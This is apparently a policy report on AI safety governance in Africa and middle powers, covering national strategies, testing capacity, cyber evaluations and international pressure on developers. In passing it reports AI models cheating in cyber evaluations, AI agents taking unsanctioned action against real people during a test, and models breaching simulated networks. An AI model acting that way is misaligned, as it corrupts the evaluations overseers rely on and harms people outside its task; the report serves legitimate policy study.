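Some binding rules already apply. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 lets people ask for a human to review an automated decision that significantly affects them, such as a refusal of credit. A regulator can enforce this right without waiting for an AI law, but it protects individuals after a decision and would do little to prevent a failure that affected every bank at once.

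Nigeria's published AI strategy received one of the two highest safety ratings from Iluobe and Selvan. The Nigeria AI Collective, one body that grew out of the strategy, brings together academics, developers, funders and civil society groups. It can advise the government and train people, but it is not a regulator. Ghana's Cabinet approved the country's AI strategy in February 2026, more than two years after its launch. Chowdhury and Das found that the Responsible AI Office the strategy promised still did not exist.

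According to Williams, South Africa was still at the framework stage of its AI strategy in December 2026, although its council had been deciding applications for genetically modified crops for over twenty years. So a state that can regulate one technology may still be slow to plan for another. But South Africa's slower planning does not mean it has less capacity than Ghana, which has a strategy but no office to carry it out.

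Rich governments have struggled with enforcement too. Chowdhury and Das noted that the European Union's AI Act has a central office of about 140 people, yet only eight of the 27 member states had formally designated their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline. They advise poorer countries to start with one well-funded regulator and two or three sectors instead of covering the whole economy. The evaluators of the UN biosafety programme had similarly suggested shorter laws for countries with few scientists.

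### The African Union's strategy and the Africa AI Council

The African Union's Executive Council, which consists of member states' ministers, endorsed the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in Accra in July 2024. The strategy is meant to guide national governments but does not bind them. It calls for more infrastructure, data, skills and investment, along with safeguards.

The strategy sorts risks into four groups, according to a summary written for the UN by the African Observatory on Responsible AI, a research body. The first is environmental damage, such as data centres' use of water and energy. The second is harm to democracy and equality, the third includes cyberattacks, bias and job losses, and the fourth is the loss of African languages and knowledge. The Observatory's examples do not include loss of control over AI.

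The Observatory also complained that no continental framework has a clear, enforceable mandate. It said African AI initiatives typically "start from ground zero, build up, run out of funds, and collapse" before the next one begins. The biosafety offices that depended on foreign grants faced the same danger.

The Africa AI Council is separate from the African Union's strategy, though its founders meant it to support the same aims. It belongs to Smart Africa, an alliance of governments, companies and development partners based in Kigali. In April 2025, 49 African countries endorsed a declaration that called for such a council. Smart Africa's board, which Kagame chairs, set up the council that November.

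Smart Africa (2025) announced the 15 members of its AI council, chosen from more than 400 applicants. Seven are ICT ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The eight "independent" members include senior staff of Google, Microsoft, the telecoms company Orange and the Gates Foundation. The others are the head of the AI company InstaDeep, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, the director of a centre for African languages and a Tunisian technology editor. The council's task is to make recommendations, so it cannot bind governments or companies. The announcement did not include a budget.

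The Africa AI Council's known work so far is preparatory. Its members first met in person in March 2026, at a mobile industry fair in Barcelona (Wolfenden, *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting*, 2026). Qhala, one of the council's supporting organisations, was preparing a governance toolkit, an index of AI talent and a plan for a research centre (ITWeb, *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*). On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and DIAL launched a network of experts to help the council's working groups with specific problems, but gave no dates for the first projects (Africapreneurs, *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective*, 2026).

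The six working groups cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. In May 2025, Wiaterek and colleagues had urged the council to convene a group on AI safety and security to prepare for the permanent task force they proposed. The governance group could take up the subject, but it is no group's main job. Wiaterek and colleagues had also predicted that the council would avoid positions favouring heavy regulation, and its membership makes that likely.

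### Who pays for the policies and helps to write them

Foreign organisations have helped with many of these documents and institutions, as they did with biosafety laws.

| Document or body | Outside partners | Their contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda's AI policy | GIZ, the German development agency; a centre linked to the World Economic Forum; The Future Society, a non-profit group | Support in developing the policy |
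| Rwanda's AI Scaling Hub | Gates Foundation and others | About $17 million |
| Nigeria's strategy | Google | A commitment of $2.1 million, and a report that guided the strategy |
| Ghana's strategy | GIZ and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture | Expertise in ethics and digital governance |
| Tanzania's and Uganda's planned strategies | UNESCO | Assessments of readiness for AI |
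| Africa AI Council | Qhala, the Carnegie Endowment and the same Rwandan centre | Help with its strategy and secretariat |

The conditions attached to this help are harder to establish than the amounts. UNESCO's are the clearest, because its readiness assessments follow a recommendation on AI ethics that its member states adopted. CIPIT traces the principles in Tanzania's assessment, including human rights, fairness and privacy, to that recommendation. The principles are sound, but a government that builds its strategy on them may not consider loss of control or a sudden end to foreign services. This shared starting point may help explain why so many strategies cover similar risks.

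Google's role in Nigeria raises a sharper conflict of interest. Chowdhury and Das point out that the company's report recommended "cloud-first" adoption, which means renting computing power over the internet before buying machines, and that Google sells such services. Renting may still be the cheapest choice for a country with few data centres, but Google is not an impartial judge of that. Despite Google's funding, Nigeria's strategy pays more attention to risk than most. A fairer test of Google's influence would be how the strategy treats dependence on foreign suppliers, which Iluobe and Selvan found neglected almost everywhere.

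China also offers help. It is planning an AI talent centre with South Africa to build skills and closer ties with Chinese institutions, according to Whitehead's *South Africa and China Plan AI Talent Centre* (2026). Countries could therefore end up with officials trained mostly by one of the two states that dominate frontier development.

The people who want Africa to take catastrophic risk more seriously have foreign connections too. Iluobe and Selvan thank attendees at a 2026 effective altruism conference in London. Many people in that movement see advanced AI as a threat to humanity. As with modified crops, these connections do not show which side is right.

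### Whether a poor state should give catastrophic risk low priority

A poor government has good reasons to give catastrophic AI risk low priority. It may be short of nurses and electricity as well as AI specialists. It cannot change how a company in California trains a model, and most of the benefit from research on loss of control would go to other countries. Iluobe and Selvan describe this as the view that AI safety is a luxury, to address once basic needs are met. They grant it some merit but offer two replies.

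One reply is that the most important risks for Africa are not distant. Altered audio clips and automated accounts inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and OpenAI reported attempts to use AI to influence a presidential election in Ghana. This is a good answer to a government that wants to postpone all AI governance, but a weak one on catastrophic risk, because the strategies already cover disinformation. The reply is stronger on dependence on foreign models, which grows and becomes harder to reverse each time another public service adopts one.

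Iluobe and Selvan also reply that governments exaggerate the conflict between safety and development. They attribute this partly to a very optimistic public debate and partly to technology companies' influence on officials' priorities. Google and Microsoft hold seats on the Africa AI Council, which makes such influence plausible, but a priority is not mistaken just because companies with an interest in it promoted it. The conflict is also real in a ministry with only a few specialists, who cannot write safety rules and run health projects at the same time.

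Political interests, as well as poverty, help explain what the strategies leave out. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, describe how networks of accounts used AI-generated images to promote the government's side during Kenya's 2024 tax protests, and they hold the state responsible. A government that gains from such methods has little reason to write about the erosion of democracy in its AI strategy.

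Spending little on loss of control is still a reasonable choice for most of these states, but leaving catastrophic risk out of the strategies is much harder to defend, because the same documents include plans to bring AI into hospitals, schools and ministries. Officials could require each of these services to keep a fallback at relatively little cost if they did so at the design stage. Rwanda has a partnership with Anthropic on health, education and the public sector, which its Ministry of Defence publicised in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership*. Any service built on Anthropic's models would be exposed to another cutoff like the one in June 2026.

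## Testing AI systems and preparing for severe harm in Africa

African clinics, banks and ministries are starting to use AI systems that developers have tested mainly for conditions in rich countries. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only about 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the World Health Organization considers necessary. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) use these figures in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* to argue that a system can pass its developer's tests and still do severe harm where the power fails and few people can check its advice. They propose a way to choose which dangers to test for but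 ran no tests.

### A threshold scaled to national income

Ireri and colleagues call a risk severe if frontier AI could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or hundreds within weeks, or cost one country 5% of its gross domestic product (GDP). Their economic threshold differs greatly from those they found in developers' policies and American state laws.

| Source of the threshold | Harm to people | Economic damage |
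|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's policy | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| New York's law | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | 5% of GDP, which is $6.5 billion for Kenya and $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe |

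A $200 billion loss would be about 6% of the United Kingdom's annual output, and the country could probably borrow enough to recover. Kenya's entire GDP is about $130 billion, so a loss far below the thresholds in developers' policies could still ruin it. Ireri and colleagues therefore want developers to also adopt thresholds relative to the size of a country's economy. These work well for a government planning for its own country but are harder for a developer to apply. One large bank theft could cross the threshold in São Tomé and Príncipe, and no company could test a model against a separate figure for every small state.

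### From hazard to harm: an attack on Kenya's networks

Ireri and colleagues trace severe harm to a combination of hazard (the source of danger), vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and exposure (the people and systems it can reach). Their example is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955 and used much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in much of Africa, where health services were weaker and more people were exposed to the same disease.

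To count as severe, a risk must also pass tests of amplification and suddenness. Amplification means that the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. Suddenness means that the harm arrives too fast for ordinary institutions to cope, so a thousand deaths spread over ten years would not qualify.

The paper lists malicious use and cascading infrastructure failures among the dangers researchers should consider. For example, criminals could use a frontier model to break into Kenya's electricity and payment networks. The criminals and their model would be the hazard. Unpatched software and a shortage of engineers who can restore the networks would be vulnerabilities, and every business, clinic and household that relies on the networks would be exposed.

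Kenya produces roughly $356 million of goods and services a day, so the 5% threshold of $6.5 billion equals about 18 days of output, or about two-thirds of the country's $10 billion in foreign reserves. If the attack cut output by a quarter, it would have to last about 73 days to reach the threshold, or less if thefts and repairs added to the losses. An outage of a few days would be an emergency but would fall well short of the economic threshold, although deaths in hospitals could still make it severe.

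The attack would easily pass the suddenness test, but it would fail the amplification test if the criminals could have done the same damage with ordinary hacking tools. The amplification test helps researchers find the dangers that AI has made worse, but the power company needs the same backups in either case. The method also starts from known kinds of harm, so it could miss entirely new ones, as Ireri and colleagues acknowledge.

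### Misalignment in unfamiliar conditions

In misalignment, the danger comes from the AI system itself. Ireri and colleagues conclude that probably no kind of misalignment is unique to Africa. Developers everywhere train models with the same mathematical methods and similar designs. If the training rewards a high score on a flawed measure, the model will learn to exploit the flaw and will do so wherever people use the model. African data differ from Western data, but the paper treats both as samples of the same range of human behaviour.

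Conditions in Africa can expose faults that AI models already have. A model may behave well in conditions similar to its training but fail in others, a problem known as distributional shift. For example, it might follow a safety rule in English but break it in a language that was rare in its training data.

The argument is convincing about training methods but weaker about data, because shared human needs do not guarantee that a model will fail in the same way everywhere. If the argument is right, though, it helps answer the objection that poor states would pay for safety research that mostly benefits others. African testers would find faults that affect users worldwide, which gives developers and richer governments a reason to fund the testing.

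### Testing on a small budget

Some of the work needs no AI system. Researchers can study past blackouts, epidemics or outbreaks of violence and ask how AI would have changed them. They can also divide the estimates between AI specialists, abroad if necessary, who judge what a model can do, and local doctors, engineers and conflict analysts, who judge what would happen if someone used that ability in their country. This division suits a state that has experienced health officials but few AI researchers.

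Ireri and colleagues also recommend tracing who is supposed to control each step of a system and what happens when they cannot. If a clinic's connection drops, for example, a nurse cannot override an AI tool's decision, so the tool should stop safely without her.

Testers can use free software such as Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which lets a team write a test once, run it on many models and vary the language or the conditions. To save money, a small model can process most of the material and pass only the difficult cases to a more expensive one. Teams can also share methods and results, so that researchers in Accra do not have to rebuild a test that already exists in Nairobi. Developers offer research grants too, but these leave testers dependent on the companies they are testing.

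The paper probably overstates the cost of testing closed models, which developers run on their own machines and rent out. It says a project that needs 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) of output could cost $6,000 a month, but at the price it gives, $10 per million tokens, that output would cost $500. Using 50 million tokens every month would cost about $6,000 a year. Salaries and local data collection would probably cost much more than the tokens.

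A short, inexpensive test can underestimate what a patient attacker would achieve, since agents in AISI's tests solved harder tasks when given more computing power. AISI also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so someone has to read what a model did as well as check its score. A small team can therefore show that a system fails, but seldom that it is safe. France's national institute advises evaluators with few resources to first identify the decision a test will inform and then start with light tests, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

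### What each kind of access allows

How much a country can test depends on its access to the model.

| Access | Tests it allows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public app or paid connection | Accuracy of medical advice in Swahili, attempts to get round safeguards in local languages, a clinic's whole system during connection failures | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Open-weight model on the tester's own machines | Behaviour after someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model, repeated tests on an unchanged copy | How a different, closed model behaves |
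| Developer's cooperation | Closed models before release or with safeguards off, the company's own monitoring | Whatever the developer withholds |

A health ministry can run many of the tests it needs before buying a system with only public access. Measuring the most dangerous abilities of a closed model takes more than that, because when the model refuses a request, testers learn only that the safeguard worked. In November 2026, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), which nobody could have done from an ordinary account.

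Tests of dangerous abilities can also cause harm. AISI disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026. It later tightened the security of its tests. A new African team would do better to start with language and reliability tests than with tests of hacking agents.

### The case for and against open-weight models

An AI team can download an open-weight model and start testing it the same week, without anyone's permission. Many officials in the UN biosafety programme, by contrast, never had an application to practise on. Open-weight models are also part of the threat. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

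In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from this result whether open-weight models would repeat the large gains that closed models made in the spring of 2026. Still, when a closed model does something alarming in a published test, governments should assume that within months criminals will be able to do the same using an open-weight model without safeguards.

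One argument against relying on open-weight models is that users don't control their release. A Brookings essay points out that developers alone decide what to share, and that OpenAI and the French company Mistral both became less open over time. A country can keep the copies it has, but they soon become outdated. Hardware is another obstacle. In a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African online platform, only 1% had their own graphics processors, the chips that run large models, and 95% used ordinary laptops or free online services. Ireri and colleagues estimate that machines for the largest open models cost $40,000 to $300,000, although a mid-sized model can run on equipment costing $4,500 to $9,000.

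Test results from one model may not apply to another. If a hospital buys a service built on Claude, it will learn little about that service's mistakes by testing DeepSeek. A ministry should therefore test the product it plans to buy, though open-weight models are a good choice for training staff and studying misuse.

### Proposals for an African AI safety institute

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and advises government on their risks. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that no African country had one, and that only 26.8% of the states it measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The paper proposed an African institute, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum. *African perspectives are missing from AI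 safety*, published by the think tank Research ICT Africa, reports that the think tank's Scott Timcke also wants an institute that works across borders.

Wiaterek and colleagues proposed a regional task force that would do similar work. Plans for national AI governance often take one to two years or longer, and the task force could fill the gap in the meantime. Once countries had their own teams, it would become a place to exchange findings. Wiaterek and colleagues suggested building on existing groups such as the ILINA Program, a research organisation. Cecil Abungu, who works there, co-wrote this proposal, the paper by Segun and colleagues, and the one on Africa-centric evaluations, so the proposals are less independent than they appear.

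Like the African Union's biosafety network ABNE, such an institute would probably depend on outside money and could only advise governments. It should not copy AISI, which took five months to build its hardest simulated network with help from a security company. Tests in African languages would cost less, and richer institutes have been slow to develop them. The Brookings essay adds that developers may be more willing to share models with testers who have a skill the companies lack.

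### Kenya's place in the international network

Kenya has belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes since its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, a report by the state broadcaster KBC, called Kenya the first and only African member. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had no institute to send, so its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it. Kenya News Agency quoted him as saying that shared approaches should make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations".

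In December 2025 the UK government announced that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The new name reflects that members mostly share methods. They have published agreed practices for automated tests, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from NIST, the American standards agency. In July 2026 they completed their first guide for independent evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, bring out a model's full ability and keep comparable records.

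Canada's institute recommended that evaluators publish their aims and methods but hold back details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. In its account of the July meeting, AISI also described papers by the institutes of Singapore and France, but none by Kenya.

A small member of the network gains contacts and a say in how others test, which Kenya could use to press for tests in Swahili. It does not gain access to unreleased models, because AISI gets that through its own voluntary arrangements with developers. Since the guides are public, Ghana can use them as easily as Kenya can. Wiaterek and colleagues expected participation to bring information about risks that nobody would share otherwise. Published records show little sign of this, though confidential warnings would leave few traces. They also wrote of Africa's "exclusion" from the network, which is fair except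 for Kenya.

### Defending power, payments and hospitals

A country can strengthen its networks without testing any model, and AISI's recent results make that work urgent. In the spring of 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a much better protected simulated network, Zero Energy, in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. An older OpenAI model had failed every time. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the successful models worked without human help and found attack routes that the designers had not planted.

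The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models extra access at the start. But Zero Energy followed many recommended security practices that a rural power company or a small savings bank may not.

Real attacks have also increased. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the number of cyberattacks had not yet risen in step with the record number of software patches. Two months later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In Africa, INTERPOL linked AI to 55% of reported cybercrime and found that reported losses had grown from $192 million to $484 million, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026). These figures are evidence of a growing crime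 problem, but not of a catastrophe. "Linked to AI" could mean only that a scammer used AI to write a message, and the losses, from an assessment covering 36 countries, are less than a thirteenth of the severe-harm threshold for Kenya alone.

The NCSC noted that attackers were still exploiting familiar weaknesses, so familiar defences still help. After the Zero Energy result, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing security patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A company with few technicians should probably start by disconnecting systems that do not need to be online, which it only has to do once, whereas rapid patching requires staff on call every day.

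Hospitals need a way to keep working when these defences fail. In 2017 a self-spreading program disrupted hospitals across England and infected more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide. Many African clinics already use paper records during power cuts. They will lose this fallback if an AI system replaces the paper and nobody keeps the forms or practises using them.

### Who gets restricted models first

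Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to 12 partners and more than 40 other organisations. The US government and AISI also had access, and Anthropic later offered it to the European Union, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and offered "trusted access" to defenders whose identity it had verified. Most other governments and central banks had no comparable access.

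Safety is a good reason to keep the list short. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and each new recipient is another place where criminals might steal access. Countries left off the list also benefit indirectly, because when a browser's makers use the model to repair it, users in Lusaka get the same update as users in London.

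That benefit does not extend to software that only one country uses. No American company is likely to look for flaws in a national tax system or a local mobile money service, so the operators of these systems have the best claim to early access. Developers could let a few vetted specialists use the model under supervision to examine such systems, without giving a whole government access to it.

Chatham House saw two options for middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China. They could align with one of those two countries, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, or they could coordinate with each other. Chatham House preferred coordination and suggested strengthening the institutes' network so that members could exchange warnings and send help in a crisis. The next major advance will almost certainly come from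 the United States or China, which makes aligning with one of them attractive, but the American order of June 2026 against foreign users of Anthropic's newest models made no exception for allies.

Coordination would not have kept those models available either. But it could spread warnings and fixes to countries that have no access of their own, if the network takes on work its members did not design it to do.

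### Incident reports and disease surveillance

If an AI tool leads one clinic to give a dangerous dose, other clinics using similar tools need to hear about it quickly. Few governments have a reliable system for reporting such incidents, but several African countries have computer incident response teams that could take reports of AI failures as well as cyberattacks. Health workers would need to be able to report near misses without fear of punishment, and someone would need the authority to tell every clinic to stop using a faulty tool.

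Developers also hold information that governments lack. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on people who had misused Claude for cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns. Its case studies included Kenya, Sudan, Mali, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026). A national team with a named contact could receive warnings of such misuse directly from developers instead of reading about it afterwards.

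Biological preparedness has had even less attention. *Risky Business*, by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found that 27% of 141 countries in the Global South had AI strategies, none of which addressed biosecurity. The count predates the Paris AI summit of February 2025, so it misses many newer strategies. At a webinar that September, Darlington Akogo, a Ghanaian AI researcher, described prompting an AI agent to design toxic substances. He warned that if someone released such a substance, "no one would know what happened". Such a design does not prove that anyone could make the substance or that it would work, but his point about detection also applies to natural diseases.

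Africa has more than 160 public health emergencies a year, most of them outbreaks of infectious disease. Laboratories and health workers able to spot an unusual cluster of cases would save lives in many of these. NTI also recommends that suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders to check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous organism. A country with no DNA manufacturer could still require its laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen. Screening costs a government little, but it covers only one route to an outbreak. Disease surveillance costs far more because it needs permanent staff, and a region with only a third of the health workers it needs will struggle to provide them.

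## Attempts by non-developer states to influence AI developers

Backups and disease surveillance can limit the harm that frontier AI does in a country, but they don't change the models. Some governments and campaigners want to influence what developers build and how carefully they test it. They have tried national laws, joint declarations and appeals through the United Nations, and some campaigners have proposed economic sanctions.

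### Four sources of influence

In 2023, most research on governing advanced AI dealt with the United States, China and Europe. Abungu and colleagues argued that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter more than researchers assumed, because of their data centres, workers, programmers and influence in international bodies.

A government that hosted data centres used for training could demand reports on large training runs, inspect the sites and make their owners check who was renting the machines. Companies could train models far from their customers because training doesn't involve constant exchanges with users. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centre capacity in India over ten years, while a data centre needed roughly 10 megawatts to host a machine that could train the leading models of the time.

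Abungu and colleagues acknowledged that companies seemed to prefer training models close to home, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in Iowa. Computing power is still concentrated in the United States and China, so hosting training has proved a weak source of influence for other countries. India could still become an important host, but a company that disliked its rules could train elsewhere.

Human feedback looked like a promising way to influence AI developers because much of the work took place in poorer countries. Workers compare a model's answers, and the developer uses their preferences to train the model to give helpful answers and avoid harmful ones. Sama, a contractor that did labelling work for OpenAI, employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India, and reportedly paid those in Kenya $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggested that governments raise wages and taxes in this industry, which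 would make highly capable AI more expensive to build.

Raising the wages of workers who give feedback on AI models would cost developers too little to give states much influence over them. Doubling the pay of a thousand workers who earn $16 a day and work 250 days a year would add $4 million to a developer's annual costs, a thousandth of the $4 billion that Amazon said in 2023 it might invest in Anthropic. Abungu and colleagues acknowledged that the leading companies might just pay. Developers can also move the work to another country or use AI models to give the feedback. Higher wages would be good for the workers, but making safety training more expensive could lead a company to do less of it.

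Later developments better support the worry about modified models. In 2023, researchers built a chatbot called Vicuna by retraining an open model from Meta on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated its answers at 92% of ChatGPT's quality, though more targeted tests suggested that such copies learned the larger model's style more than its knowledge. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by only months on cyber tasks. Abungu and colleagues wanted programmers who modify the most capable models to assess the risks and report them to the government. Honest companies in Bangalore or Singapore would follow such a rule, but criminals would not, and it would not affect a foreign developer's decision to release the model.

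Abungu and colleagues' argument that states without frontier developers can exert influence through international bodies has held up better than the rest of their case. They based it on precedents. In 2001 developing countries, led by South Africa and the African group at the World Trade Organization, won a declaration that let governments override drug patents to protect public health. In 2015 India helped secure a climate agreement that called for rich countries to do more than poor ones. Since 2023, states without frontier developers have also gained more forums for discussing AI, including a UN dialogue open to every member.

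But developing countries mostly used those treaties to win more freedom for themselves. Neither is an example of poor states stopping a company in a rich country from making something. Abungu and colleagues also warned that the same diplomatic influence could weaken safety rules if governments came to believe that highly capable AI was essential to their development. The African strategies published since then all put development first, which makes this a serious possibility.

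### A coalition to stop superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI safety, want middle powers to use economic pressure to stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every kind of thinking. They believe it could cause human extinction or give one country permanent control over all the others. A middle power can't win the race to build superintelligence or stop the race alone, so the two organisations propose a binding agreement.

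1. The agreement takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people.
2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them.
3. If a country pursues dangerous research without accepting inspection, members impose penalties that rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation.
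4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Coalition members would agree in advance on what would trigger action and would act together, so that the target couldn't easily punish one of them alone. As the coalition grew, staying outside it would bring greater disadvantages. Eventually the United States or China might gain more from joining than from racing.

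The European Union and India together would roughly meet both thresholds. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but less than 3% of the world's economic output, so an African bloc could help meet the population threshold but would add little toward the economic one.

The plan needs a separate inspection system, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) could provide. The proposed agreement would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to make it safe. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that supports such a delay, argues that even a partial coalition could be effective if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

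Some middle powers control parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch have ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, but so far they have used this leverage largely as the United States wanted. IEP at Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* describes how the United States pressed them to also stop selling some older machines to China, and brought its support for Ukraine into the talks. The Dutch government gave way in June 2023. It has since joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*.

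The same thing could happen to a coalition. The United States could offer one member a good trade deal and threaten another with tariffs, and the first to leave would probably get the best terms. The proposers acknowledge this problem and suggest heavy penalties for defectors. A poor member would also face serious losses from the start. If Kenya restricted AI services from the United States and China, it would impose on itself a longer version of the June 2026 cutoff.

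Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that middle powers help the United States beat China, and use the American need for allies as leverage so that they aren't left behind. This advice is for countries such as Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. A low-income state has much less to offer the United States.

### Leicht's case against outside pressure

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht praised the coalition plan for its honesty about how much pressure would be needed, but he saw the need for that much pressure as a reason to abandon the aim. He called the plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and thought middle powers differed too much politically to carry it out.

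Leicht argued more broadly in early 2026 that outsiders can no longer govern American technology. European privacy law spread abroad partly because officials wrote it while few senior politicians were paying attention, but everyone is now paying attention to AI. If a European rule became a real burden, the developer could ask the US government for help, and European governments would have to fear retaliation. Leicht saw no way that the US government would let other countries decide what American companies may develop.

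Leicht also thought the attempts did harm. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States can portray it as a European import. In middle powers, governments under economic strain are unlikely to trust advisers who want to use the country's limited influence on a global mission. He would prefer safety advocates to work on defences against misuse, on lost jobs and tax revenue, and on national AI strategies. He accepted that a middle power might one day influence AI development, but only after becoming stronger by pursuing its own interests.

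The Dutch experience supports Leicht's claim about coercion. His claim about credibility is plausible but harder to check, because he relies on his own reading of the political mood and cites few specific cases of advocates losing influence.

### The AI Act and the European market

The European Union's AI Act is the best test of whether access to a market can change what developers do, because no other non-developer market is as large and as closely regulated. The Act became law in 2024. It sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them and reduce the dangers. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Under the text adopted in 2024, the European Commission could begin fining these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue in August 2026.

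The record so far is mixed. Leicht pointed to repeated delays in enforcing the Act but accepted that the Act's weaknesses affected its general-purpose rules less, and that the code's safety chapter was an effective tool. It is unclear whether the Commission has used its power to fine since August. Leicht's main prediction, that Europe would back down once a rule seriously hurt an American developer, therefore remains untested.

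The EU AI Act is still unusual in legally binding developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) recorded the rules in force or in preparation on 30 July 2026 in 19 countries and the European Union. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions covered at least three of four subjects: risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and none outside the European Union required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every testing body lacked the power to act on its findings.

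Whether the Act protects people outside Europe depends on whether a company has to change its model or only its documents. Schwab and colleagues report the argument that developers can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documents. A company could write a full risk assessment for EU regulators and a short notice for Kenyan ones at little extra cost. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would be expensive.

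Both arguments could be right about different duties. If European rules led a developer to add stronger safeguards against helping with weapons, those safeguards would probably apply in Kenya too. But Kenya's officials might never see the risk assessment, which they would need to judge whether the safeguards worked in Swahili. A country can therefore benefit from European law without gaining the information or authority it needs to govern AI itself.

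Several governments want to impose their own obligations on AI providers. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding obligations in their sample, and that Brazil and Chile were legislating ahead of several G7 members. Enforcing such obligations would be much harder than drafting them, since Kenya's economy, for example, is less than a hundredth the size of the European Union's.

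### The Paris Call

Governments have also jointly asked developers for commitments. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the Finnish president's website. They asked for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that they wanted countries to share incident reports.

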